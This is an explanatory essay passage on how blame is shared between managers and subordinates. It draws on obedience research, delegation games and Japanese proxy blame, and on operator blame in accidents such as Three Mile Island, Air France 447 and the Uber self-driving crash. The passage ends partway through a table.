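The double standard concerns how people judge owners and parents relative to those in their charge. Participants gave Jim fairly similar ratings for praise and blame. They praised the dog much more for a good result than they blamed it for a bad one, so the owner looked worse by comparison only when something went wrong. In a third experiment, which asked 402 people only about dogs and their owners, owners received about as much blame as the dog and much less praise.

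Washington and Friedman suggest that employees are different because they are autonomous adults. A guard can understand whom he is attacking and choose not to attack, so people can blame him without blaming his employer. Dogs, robots and young children seem less able to bear blame, although people readily praise them. This explanation would also fit other research that Washington and Friedman cite, in which people held parents more responsible for the crimes of younger children than for those of older ones.

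The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how autonomous the employee was. An adult guard also differs from a dog in that his employer has less physical control over him and people can expect him to apologise or pay for the damage. The exception can't be due entirely to employees acting outside their jobs. Taking the bear had nothing to do with Ari's work in the park, but dealing with intruders was the guard's job, and participants still blamed him more than his employer.

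These results seem to conflict with how people blamed the manager who let a technician decide. The most likely reason for the difference is that the manager had proposed the harmful option and shown that he didn't care, while Jim had done neither. Jim also had no stated duty to check on the guard that evening. The warehouse supervisor's case falls between these two. If people know only that she was in charge, they may well blame the worker more, since he is an adult and did the shelving himself. They have more reason to blame her if they learn that she was supposed to check the shelf and didn't.

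### "I was ordered to"

An employee who follows an order has less autonomy than one who decides for himself. Hamilton and the social psychologist Herbert Kelman wrote about such cases in their 1989 book *Crimes of Obedience*. A crime of obedience is an act that a subordinate carries out because an authority wants it, but that the wider community considers illegal or immoral. The idea is paradoxical because subordinates normally ought to obey.

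Their main example was the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers in March 1968. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder in 1971, although he said he had been following orders. Soon afterwards, Kelman and Lee Lawrence surveyed nearly 1,000 Americans. Fifty-eight percent disapproved of putting Calley on trial, and 34% approved. When asked what they would do if ordered to shoot everyone in a village suspected of helping the enemy, including women and children, 51% said they would shoot and 33% said they would refuse. Sixty-seven percent thought most people would shoot.

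People who opposed Calley's trial said, among other reasons, that it was unfair to send a man to war and then prosecute him for doing his duty, and that he was taking the blame for his superiors. Supporters of the trial could reply that even a soldier in combat has no right to kill defenceless civilians. These answers show that many Americans accepted orders as an excuse, but they are a poor measure of how much people blamed Calley. A person could think him guilty of a terrible crime and still object to trying him while more senior officers went free. People's opinions of the war may also have influenced their answers.

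Calley was also a superior, since he commanded a platoon. Hamilton points out that Calley had both kinds of responsibility, because he was close to the killing and had authority over others who took part. His own superiors had greater obligations to oversee what happened, yet none received a criminal penalty. Excusing the subordinate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone above him will be punished. Hamilton notes that a court could acquit the soldier because of his orders and the officer because he was far away.

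The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein broke the defence of following orders down into duress and ignorance, since a soldier is under pressure to obey and may not know that the order is illegal. Hamilton thinks this leaves out the soldier's duty to obey, which exists even when nobody threatens him. Duress is a weak excuse if he could have refused without much harm to himself, and ignorance fails if anyone could see that the order was wrong. The duty to obey depends on the superior's right to give the order. When Hamilton was writing, an obedient soldier was guilty under most military codes only if the order was "manifestly" illegal or a reasonable person would have known that it was illegal.

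Workplace experiments suggest that orders partly excuse the people who follow them, especially those at the bottom of a hierarchy. In a survey that also covered Moscow and Tokyo, Hamilton and Sanders asked people in Washington to rate the responsibility of someone at a fertiliser factory for chemical waste that made people ill. A foreman who dumped the waste on his own initiative scored 91.7 out of 100, compared with 73.2 if the plant manager had told him to do it. When the manager was the one responsible, orders from above lowered his score only from 89.7 to 85.1. In a story about a dangerous drug, orders lowered a laboratory technician's score from 81.1 to 54.9, but lowered the score of the scientist in charge only from 82.8 to 77.6.

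The people in the middle may have been blamed more partly because their instructions were vaguer. The foreman was ordered to dump waste in the river, while the manager's vice-president only told him to save money. Hamilton and Sanders defend this difference as realistic, since instructions do become vaguer towards the top, but it means that their results can't separate the effect of rank from that of a vague instruction. In practice, supervisors often have a middle rank and receive vague instructions. If the site manager tells the warehouse supervisor to cut costs and she drops the evening check, she has obeyed him, but dropping the check was her own choice.

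Orders shift blame from the subordinate to the superior most clearly when the superior wanted the harm. Gantman and colleagues describe research by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw about a government that causes a food shortage, and hungry workers who then attack a village. Participants held the workers less responsible, and the government more, if the government had created the shortage to bring about the attack. An order excuses the subordinate less when he or she also wanted the result. In a study that Carroll summarises, hijackers force a man at gunpoint to shoot his friend. Participants judged him more harshly if he secretly wanted his friend dead.

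But using a subordinate also protects the superior from some blame. Gantman and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Neeru Paharia and others, in which participants blamed people less for having someone else carry out a harmful plan than for carrying it out themselves. The plan was the same, so the planner's distance from the act seems to have reduced the blame.

### Paying to punish a delegate

In 2012, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published the best-known economic experiment on this protection. Four people share 20 points, which the experimenters later convert into cash. Player A can choose a fair split, which gives everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gives nine each to A and a second player, B, and one each to the two recipients. A can also leave the choice to B. A recipient can then pay to reduce the earnings of A, B or both.

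Recipients punished mainly A when A chose the unfair split, but mainly B when A delegated the decision and B chose it. They punished A much less in the second case than in the first. Players in A's position evidently expected this, because the threat of punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

Bartling and Fischbacher explained the punishments with a measure of responsibility, based roughly on how much each player's choice raised the chance of an unfair result. This measure predicted punishment better than the outcome alone or the players' intentions. Suppose a recipient initially sees a 40% chance of an unfair split, rising to 60% if A delegates. If B then chooses the unfair split, the chance becomes 100%. A has added 20 percentage points and B has added 40, so B deserves more of the punishment. If A had chosen the unfair split directly, A would have added all 60.

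This reasoning seems fair as long as B could have chosen the fair split. In a 2013 follow-up, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman let B choose only between two unfair splits. Delegating therefore guaranteed an unfair result, so by the same measure A should have been punished as much as for choosing an unfair split directly. B should not have been punished for the unfairness at all, because B could not make the result any fairer.

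Recipients still punished A less for delegating than for acting directly, and players who delegated kept more of their money as a result. Recipients also punished B more than when A made the choice, but not if B could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits. They seem to have punished B for choosing, even though neither option was fair.

This is more worrying for overseers than the original experiment was. People largely excused the lifeguard who couldn't reach both swimmers. The powerless intermediary couldn't prevent the unfair result either, but her choice helped determine its exact form. People may find it easier to excuse someone who could do nothing than someone who made a choice that hardly mattered.

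### Why the games and the stories differ

Giving the decision to a technician did not reduce the manager's blame in the spare-part story, but players in the games were punished much less when they gave the decision to another player. The story and the games differ in several ways that could explain this.

Player A, unlike a manager, has no continuing duty to oversee the other person and can't overrule him or take the decision back. The experimenters assign A and B their roles, and B is not A's employee in any ordinary sense. If people blame managers for failing to intervene, as Willemsen and colleagues suggest, that part of the blame is absent in a game where A can't intervene.

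The superiors also differ in how much they reveal about what they want. The manager recommends the part and says that he doesn't care about the environment. Player A says nothing when delegating, so recipients can imagine that A hoped B would be fair. This difference can't explain why delegating still protected A when B had only unfair options, because A had made a fair result impossible.

Punishment also differs from blame. Participants reading a story can give both people a high rating for free, whereas recipients in a game have just lost money and must pay for each punishment. They may concentrate on the player whose choice settled their loss, even if they think both behaved badly. A reader who has lost nothing may find it easier to consider earlier choices. It would help to have recipients rate blame as well as punish, and to give player A a duty to supervise B and the power to reverse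 B's choice. If A then received most of the punishment, the difference would come from the role. If B still received most of it, money and anger would explain more of the difference.

Until someone runs that experiment, the stories are probably a better guide to how outsiders judge a manager with continuing authority, and the games to how victims respond to someone who hands over a decision completely. Neither gives much reason to think that a person who receives a decision without the power to make it well will escape blame. Suppose the site manager has only two shelves for the chemicals, knows that both are unsafe, and asks the supervisor to choose one. If she chooses the left shelf and it catches fire, the form will show that she chose it, even though the other shelf was just as dangerous.

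## Do cultures differ in how they blame leaders?

Cultures differ in how they blame leaders, though less than one might expect from famous resignations. In the best-known experiments, Japanese participants held leaders more responsible for an accident than Americans did, even if the leader arrived afterward. But both groups blamed a leader much more if the leader could have prevented the harm.

Suppose the warehouse site's manager retires the day after the fire, and a new manager starts the following Monday. The new manager didn't cause the fire and couldn't have prevented it, so on the path model nobody should blame her. But people sometimes expect a leader in her position to apologise, take a pay cut or resign.

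### Leaders who answer for what happened before them

Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, give several examples from Japan. In 1996, the public learned that negligence at the Health Ministry had led to blood products contaminated with HIV, and that hundreds of people with haemophilia had died. The minister apologised and took a 20% pay cut, although he had joined the ministry long after the harm was done. In 2002, the director of a Tokyo hospital resigned over a medical accident and a cover-up that had both happened before the director took the job.

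The 1985 crash of a Japan Airlines jet, which killed 520 people, is a more famous but less clear case. According to Columbia Business School's *The Blame Game* (2007), the airline's president, Yasumoto Takagi, apologised on television, bowed and resigned, then travelled the country to apologise to the victims' families. Nobody had yet identified the cause of the crash, but Takagi was already running the airline when it happened, so people may have suspected that his policies contributed to it.

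These cases puzzled Zemba and colleagues because earlier research had found that East Asians are more likely than North Americans to trace an ambiguous event, such as an accident, to a group rather than a person. For example, Japanese newspapers covering corporate scandals referred to the company as a cause more often than American newspapers did. One might expect people who see the organisation as the cause not to blame individuals.

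The researchers' solution was proxy blame, in which people blame a leader because she stands for an organisation, whether or not she played a part in the harm. It works roughly like this:

1. An employee causes harm while doing the organisation's work.
2. The observer sees the organisation as the cause and holds it responsible.
3. The observer wants to punish the organisation, but it can't go to prison or feel ashamed.
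4. The observer extends the blame to whoever represents the organisation now.

The fourth step explains why the new manager's arrival date is a poor defence. People judge her by the position she holds when they assign blame, not by where she was on the night of the fire. In a separate study, Zemba found some support for the third step. Participants who held an organisation more responsible also held its innocent manager more responsible, but only when the organisation was difficult to punish directly.

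### A speeding driver and his two managers

Zemba and colleagues first tested the idea by writing to a random sample of 1,000 adults in Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo. About 42% replied, and 325 people took part in the experiment. They read a story in which an employee of a shipping company hits someone while speeding. The company forbids speeding, but the driver does it habitually. His manager retires just after the accident and a new one takes over.

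In one version, the driver was working. In the others, he was using his own vehicle on a holiday to help either a friend or his manager move house. Participants rated everyone's responsibility from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully). When he was working, they gave the company an average of 3.52 and the new manager 2.06. When he was helping a friend, the averages were 1.78 and 1.50. Once the researchers controlled for the company's rating, whether the driver had been at work had no significant effect on the new manager's rating. This is what we would expect if blame passes from the company to the manager, but participants answered all the questions in one questionnaire, so they may not have judged the company first.

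Respondents rated the former manager's responsibility at 3.11 when the driver was working, about a point higher than his successor's. His failure in that case was an omission, because he had not prevented an employee from speeding. His rating was 2.35 when the driver had been helping him move and 1.95 when the driver had been helping a friend. These Japanese respondents therefore cared a good deal about what a manager had done or failed to do, and proxy blame seems to add to ordinary blame rather than replace it.

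People who held the new manager responsible seem to have been blaming him, not just saying that it was now his job to fix the problem. To check this, the researchers asked what he should do and what should happen to him. People who held him more responsible were more likely to think that he should apologise and lose money, but no more likely to think that he should improve safety training or monitoring.

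One weakness of the story is that the new manager could have been working elsewhere in the company at the time of the accident, so some respondents may have imagined that he had some influence over the driver.

### A principal who arrived after the poisoning

The second experiment removed this ambiguity and compared two countries. Its participants were 56 students at Stanford and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan. They read about a school cook who forgets to refrigerate some eggs, which give a pupil food poisoning. In one version, the principal retires after the incident and somebody from outside the school takes over. In the other, the present principal has run the school for five years. Participants indicated from 1 ("I don't think so") to 4 ("I think so") whether each party was responsible:

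| Who was responsible? | New principal: US | New principal: Japan | Long-serving principal: US | Long-serving principal: Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| School | 2.94 | 3.84 | 2.65 | 3.48 |
| Present principal | 1.29 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| Former principal | 2.32 | 3.13 | 1.13 | 1.55 |

The Japanese students blamed both principals more than the Americans did, by 0.87 points for the new principal and 0.83 points for the long-serving one. The new principal had arrived too late to prevent the poisoning, and this excuse lowered blame by about the same amount in both groups, 0.88 points among the Americans and 0.84 among the Japanese.

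The Japanese students rated the principal, but not the cook, higher than the Americans did. The difference for the principal remained significant after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, so it was not just a habit of using the top of the scale.

Students who held the school more responsible also held the new principal more responsible, as we would expect if blame reaches the principal through the school. This accounted for part of the difference between the countries, and the remaining difference was only marginally significant. The former principal's rating did not help predict the new principal's once the school's rating was taken into account, so the new principal doesn't seem to have inherited blame from the former one.

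Zemba and colleagues also asked students whether the new principal was in a position to represent the school. The more a student thought she was, the more strongly blame for the school correlated with blame for the principal. Perceived control over the incident had no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that people blame a proxy because of what she represents rather than because of what she could have controlled.

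The result about representing the school is good evidence for proxy blame, but the result about control is weaker than it seems. The researchers had excluded two American students who thought the new principal could have prevented the poisoning. The remaining students all thought the principal could have done little or nothing, so their answers varied too little for control to predict much. The comparison with the long-serving principal is a better test, and the ability to prevent the harm made a large difference there in both countries.

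The Japanese students' average of 2.16 for the new principal is also closest to the answer "not much". When asked whether the new principal should take a pay cut, they averaged 1.84, typically a softer no than the Americans' flat no, which averaged 1.03. The experiment shows a real difference between the groups, but not that most Japanese students thought the new principal deserved punishment.

### Two factories and a merger

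Most leaders are not newcomers, so the third experiment kept the same chief executives in charge throughout. In its scenario, two factories on a lake each release a waste that is harmless on its own. The wastes combine into a poison, and years later people living by the lake fall ill. Even the most advanced science could not have predicted this. Depending on the version, the factories belong to one company, to two separate companies, or to two companies that merged after releasing the waste.

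A merger can't change what either executive did or knew years earlier, so if people blame leaders only for their own conduct, they should judge the executives of the merged company like those of two separate companies. If people blame leaders as proxies, they should judge these executives more like ones who had always run a single company, because the executives now represent both factories.

Eighty-one students in each country rated the executives' responsibility from 0 to 10. The Americans gave them 5.93 on average when the companies were separate, 4.96 after a merger and 7.22 when there had always been one company. The Japanese averages were 6.93, 8.41 and 8.22, in the same order. The Japanese students treated merged companies like a single company, as the proxy theory predicts, while the Americans treated them like two separate ones.

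Both groups blamed the executives more than the path model would suggest. Nobody could have foreseen the poison, yet even the Americans rated the blame for executives of a single company above 7 out of 10. Proxy blame may partly explain this, but participants may also have doubted that the danger was unforeseeable.

The national difference could also come from law rather than ways of thinking, since Japanese students may have pictured Japanese companies and courts, and Americans their own. To test this, Zemba and colleagues compared the Asian Americans and European Americans in their sample. The Asian Americans' average rose from 5.13 for separate companies to 6.14 after a merger, while the European Americans' fell from 5.56 to 3.91. This is suggestive, but there were only about 25 Asian Americans, or roughly eight for each version. The statistical test also combined the merger version with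 the single-company version, where the Asian Americans' average was 8.00, so the merger may have contributed little to the significant result.

Holding the company more responsible also explained only a small part of the overall gap between Japanese and American ratings of the executives. The experiment did not identify what else made the Japanese students harsher.

### Moscow, Tokyo and Washington

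The stories about the fertiliser factory and the dangerous drug come from surveys in 1993, which are useful here because the respondents were random samples of adults rather than students. Interviewers questioned 602 people in and around Washington by telephone, and 600 in Tokyo and 597 in Moscow at home. Response rates were between 64% and 70%. Respondents also heard about a car with a dangerous design fault and a newspaper that suppressed a story about toxic waste.

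In *Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies*, Sanders and Hamilton (1996) varied whether the wrongdoer in each story was junior or mid-level. They also varied his state of mind, which made the harm more or less his fault, and whether he acted alone, went along with colleagues or followed a superior's instructions. They report that both what people did and their position affected how responsible they seemed.

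Rank also affected support for punishment. Sanders, Yuasa and Hamilton (1998), in *The Institutionalization of Sanctions for Wrongdoing inside Organizations*, asked respondents whether anything should be done to the wrongdoer. In the car story, 84% of respondents in Moscow said yes when he was head of the design team, and 69% when he was an ordinary engineer. The figures were 64% and 46% in Tokyo, and 64% and 57% in Washington. His state of mind made a significant difference in only about half of the comparisons, perhaps because two of the stories varied it very subtly.

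Following orders was a better excuse in Tokyo than in Washington or Moscow. On average, the share of Tokyo respondents who wanted something done to the wrongdoer was 23 percentage points lower when he followed instructions than when he acted alone. The difference was 15 points in Washington and 14 in Moscow. Going along with colleagues was a partial excuse in Tokyo and Moscow, but respondents in Washington treated it much like acting alone.

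The newspaper story is the closest of the four to an overseer's failure, because the journalist kept quiet about the waste but didn't create it. Only 41% of respondents in Tokyo and 42% in Washington wanted anything done to him, well below the figures for the other stories. In Moscow, 73% did. Sanders and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the newspaper's secondary role in the harm, which fits the findings of experiments on omission bias. But a journalist has no authority over a polluting factory, so people might be less forgiving of someone whose job was to supervise it.

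The cities differed most in the punishments they chose. These are some of the answers about the fertiliser factory, as percentages of those who named a punishment:

| Proposed punishment | Tokyo | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer should make amends or get retraining | 34 | 1 | 7 |
| Employer should demote him | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| Employer should fire him | 6 | 28 | 25 |
| Company should apologise or make amends | 82 | 13 | 19 |
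| Company should face a specific legal penalty | 2 | 30 | 32 |

In 1993, people in Tokyo mostly wanted the wrongdoer or the company to repair the damage and the relationship, while people in Washington and Moscow more often wanted to remove the individual or take the company to court. Some people in Moscow said the wrongdoer should be "brought to responsibility", which meant a disciplinary hearing at work. Earlier surveys had found a similar contrast between Japanese cities and both Detroit and Moscow.

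The preference for apologies may help explain why Japanese leaders make so many of them. A company can apologise only through a person, and its leader is the obvious choice. Sanders and colleagues also note that Japanese law rarely held companies responsible for corporate crime. If people turn to a proxy when they can't easily punish the organisation, as Zemba found, then more similar laws could remove some of the difference between Japan and the United States.

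The adults in these surveys showed no sign of the first difference on which the proxy theory depends, that Japanese observers hold an organisation more responsible than Americans do. Zemba and colleagues expected this difference and found it among students. But adults in Tokyo gave the company in these stories an average responsibility of 89 out of 100, compared with 91 in Washington. Both averages are so near the top of the scale that they might conceal a difference, and it is easier to blame a company for deliberate or careless wrongdoing than for a cook's mistake.

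In Moscow, the average for the company was only 60, and many respondents held the wrongdoer's boss more responsible than the company. This doesn't fit the idea that people in any collectivist society will blame the group. Zemba and colleagues make a narrower claim about whether people see groups as causes, and their evidence came only from East Asia.

The surveys are more than thirty years old, and the Moscow interviews took place soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. The surveys also included no leader who had arrived after the harm, so they don't show whether ordinary adults in Tokyo blame proxies more than adults in Washington do. Hamilton and Sanders, in *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* (1996), used the same surveys to study how respondents' backgrounds affected their judgments. They found that the details of a case mattered more than the respondent's social position, but that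 education had some effect on judgments of responsibility. This is a reason to be cautious about the proxy experiments with students, who are younger and better educated than most people who would judge a real company.

### Rank in five countries

More recent research suggests that people well beyond Japan and the United States also tend to blame the senior person more. *Whom to blame and whom to praise* (Kaspar, Newen and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and colleagues, 2023) then compared those two countries with China, Poland and the United States.

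Willemsen and colleagues asked participants in five countries to judge two people of different rank who made a decision together. In every country, participants blamed the higher-ranked person more and saw that person as more of a cause. The size of the difference varied by country, and the researchers link this to how each culture thinks about hierarchy.

The results from the five countries are good evidence that the effect of rank is not specific to one country, but they are not evidence of proxy blame, because the superior took part in the decision and had different duties of care from the subordinate. People in all five countries might blame a site manager who helped choose an unsafe shelf without blaming her successor at all.

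Americans may sometimes blame proxies too. Zemba and colleagues mention American baseball managers, who can lose their jobs over a bad season they did not cause. They suggest that people see a team as a single agent because its members depend heavily on each other. If so, the difference between the countries may lie partly in which groups people see this way. A close-knit warehouse crew, for example, might attract more proxy blame than a company with offices in ten cities.

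### Apologising without being at fault

Leaders may accept blame even when the public doesn't think they are at fault. Michael Morris, one of the three researchers behind the proxy experiments, told Columbia Business School that Japanese chief executives often apologise before anyone demands it, and compared this to "a ritual suicide". The apology shows that the company takes the harm seriously and lets people begin to trust it again. On this view, the health minister's pay cut reflects what his office required of him and is little evidence of whether people thought he had done wrong.

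The experiments suggest that ritual is not the whole explanation. In Kashiwa, people who held the new manager more responsible were also more likely to want him to lose money, which is hard to explain if they saw him only as a spokesman. But the low ratings for the new principal suggest that proxy blame is fairly weak when people know the leader was not involved. After a real accident, people often don't know whether the person in charge was involved, and may assume so.

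The same apology could have different effects in different countries. Morris advises an American running a Japanese firm to apologise after an accident even if she played no part in it, because people may otherwise think she is shirking her duty. He warns Japanese managers in the United States that an apology could look like a confession. This advice follows from the theory, but Zemba and colleagues did not measure how people react to apologies. They also leave open whether blaming a proxy restores trust.

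An apology from the new site manager could still do some good. She can speak for the company, pay the driver's hospital bill and have the chemicals stored separately, even though she wasn't there on the night of the fire. From Monday, she also has the duty and the means to prevent another fire, so she can be accountable for what happens next.

She would be accountable for the first fire in name only, because she never had the means to prevent it. If she resigned over it, someone would have faced a consequence, but the company would learn nothing about why nobody checked the shelf. Zemba and colleagues recommend that after an accident in East Asia, a company should sanction both the employees who helped cause it and an executive who represents the whole organisation. Following this advice would at least require the company to find out what the worker, the supervisor and the retired manager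 had done.

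## Why are frontline operators blamed after accidents?

Operators often take the blame after an accident because their mistake came last and left the clearest evidence. Decisions higher up are harder to trace, and the organisation that made them may be running the inquiry.

In the experiments on rank, which seem to conflict with this, people blamed a manager more than a technician, but they knew what the manager had proposed and how little he cared. People who hear about a real accident usually know much less about the person in charge, as did the participants who mostly blamed Jim's security guard rather than Jim.

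### What comes to light first

Frontline operators are often blamed because their mistakes are easier to trace than their managers' decisions. After a warehouse fire, for example, anyone can see which shelf burned, and the roster shows who stacked it. If the site manager had cancelled a second evening round eight months earlier to save money, the only record might be a line in a budget, and nobody would look for it unless they already suspected that staffing mattered. Hindsight also makes the worker's mistake look more avoidable than it was.

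The company also has reasons to blame the worker and look no further. It can retrain or dismiss him and reopen the site, whereas fixing thin staffing may mean hiring people at every site it owns. It holds the budgets, rosters and emails, so it can influence how much outsiders learn even when somebody else writes the report. Evidence of other causes can go unnoticed without a cover-up, because a manager who sincerely thinks the worker was careless has no reason to search her own files for it.

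In *Human error*, an article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) described similar attractions of blaming individuals. He wrote that blaming a person is more emotionally satisfying than blaming an institution, that it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from anything the institution did, and that blaming a person is legally more convenient, at least in Britain.

### Two ways to explain a mistake

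The person approach, as Reason called it, traces accidents to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of people at the "sharp end", such as nurses, surgeons and pilots. Its remedies therefore include warning posters, extra procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit.

People who take the system approach expect mistakes even in the best organisations. They treat errors as consequences of the conditions in which people work, and try to find out why the defences against them failed. Reason compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each alarm, procedure or human check has holes, which open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up.

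Some holes in a system's defences come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or machine. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing and untrustworthy alarms, which designers, procedure writers and senior managers create, often long before the accident. Reason cited Chernobyl as a case where both matter. The operators wrongly switched off one safety system after another. Followers of the person approach often look no further than such acts, although they nearly always have causes higher up in the system.

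A hypothetical calculation shows how looking only at the operator can mislead. Suppose the worker shelves something wrongly one night in ten, the supervisor's evening round misses one mistake in ten, and the alarm fails to catch one in ten of the rest. If these failures are independent, a mistake gets through all three about one night in 1,000. If the company drops the evening round, the figure rises to one night in 100. The worker is exactly as careful as before, but accidents are ten times as common. An investigator who examines only the worker will find a real mistake and miss what changed. (In practice the failures are rarely independent, since one round of budget cuts can weaken several defences at once.)

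The best argument for the system approach is that similar circumstances tend to produce similar errors whoever is on duty, so replacing the worker leaves the danger in place. Reason also cited a figure from aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. This suggests that punishment is usually the wrong response to a lapse, but it does not measure how often inquiries blame operators unfairly. Reason still accepted that some conduct deserves blame. He thought organisations needed a "just culture", in which people agree on the line between blameless and blameworthy conduct.

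### Investigators find what they look for

Several researchers who study safety in complex work, including David Woods and Sidney Dekker, attribute the focus on operators partly to how accidents are investigated. An investigator begins with the harm and works backwards. Every cause has earlier causes, so the investigator has to decide where to stop. They may be tempted to stop at the first thing that looks abnormal and that somebody knows how to correct, which is often a person breaking a rule. On this view, "human error" is a judgment people make after the event, and a good inquiry treats it as something to explain.

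Suppose the warehouse company's accident form has boxes for the rule broken and the employee who broke it. Whoever fills it in will write down the worker's name. If the form instead has boxes for which checks should have caught the mistake and why they did not, the same person may discover the cancelled round.

However, every organisation has some understaffing and some clumsy procedures, so an investigator who has learned to look for latent conditions will always find a few, whether or not they contributed to the accident. For both workers' mistakes and latent conditions, it helps to ask whether changing them would have made this accident less likely, and by how much. Avoiding the worker's mistake clearly would have. Keeping the cancelled round would have too, if it would probably have caught the mistake. A general complaint about the company's "culture" may be too vague to test.

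### Moral crumple zones

Automation gives investigators another reason to blame the operator, because a machine that worked as designed can look faultless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the moral version as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

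Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not supply more water because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. A misleading indicator led them to think there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

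Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident much worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Early news coverage relied on press releases from the managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

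The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Lowering the nose would have saved it. But when the stall became extreme, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing with his stick. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice at flying by hand. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

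French investigators described a combination of causes, including the design of the warnings and the pilots' training, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. Under those rules, an autopilot works properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if taking over in that time is hard. The sensors had failed, but the autopilot had met this standard, so only the pilot could be said to have malfunctioned. In 1974, the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer proposed replacing the category "pilot error" with more specific ones, such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design.

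Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed a computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Elish points to several differences from her other cases. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already faulted the manufacturer. The technicians could not know about the malfunction unless patients complained of pain. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended.

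Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. We also can't use them to separate the effect of news coverage on blame from the effect of the facts. An experiment could do that by giving every reader the same facts and varying only whether the operator's mistake or the control room's design came first.

"Limited control" also covers different situations. The Therac-25 technicians could hardly have prevented the first overdose. The Air France pilots had the information and the time to recover, as Elish acknowledges, but their training and the cockpit made recovering much harder. Blaming the pilots is less obviously a mistake than blaming someone who could do nothing, although blaming them alone is a mistake. The most famous accident involving a self-driving car raises the same difficulty.

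### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. She was both the car's operator and its overseer, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data, a camera in the cabin and phone records. These are the main events according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

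| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, after which an attentive driver should have seen Herzberg | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
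| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber prohibited operators from using phones. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, once for 26 seconds. She told investigators that she had put her phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

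The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to avoid hitting her. Vasquez therefore probably had enough time to brake, unlike the warehouse supervisor whose alarm gave her ten seconds when she needed 22. Vasquez also had a duty to watch the road and a working brake, but she was looking at her phone during those seconds.

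The NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention when a machine is reliable. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Complacency helps explain why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a show for an entire trip, which the investigators called deliberate.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

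Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, with a tablet that made recording easier. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. The change removed a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to look up.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. So people at the company knew that operators sometimes used their phones and had a way to identify them. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a reward for her performance in the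 last quarter of 2017.

The software also had weaknesses. It could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Volvo's simulations suggested might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had switched them off because their radar could interfere with Uber's radar.

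Uber changed all of these arrangements afterwards:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
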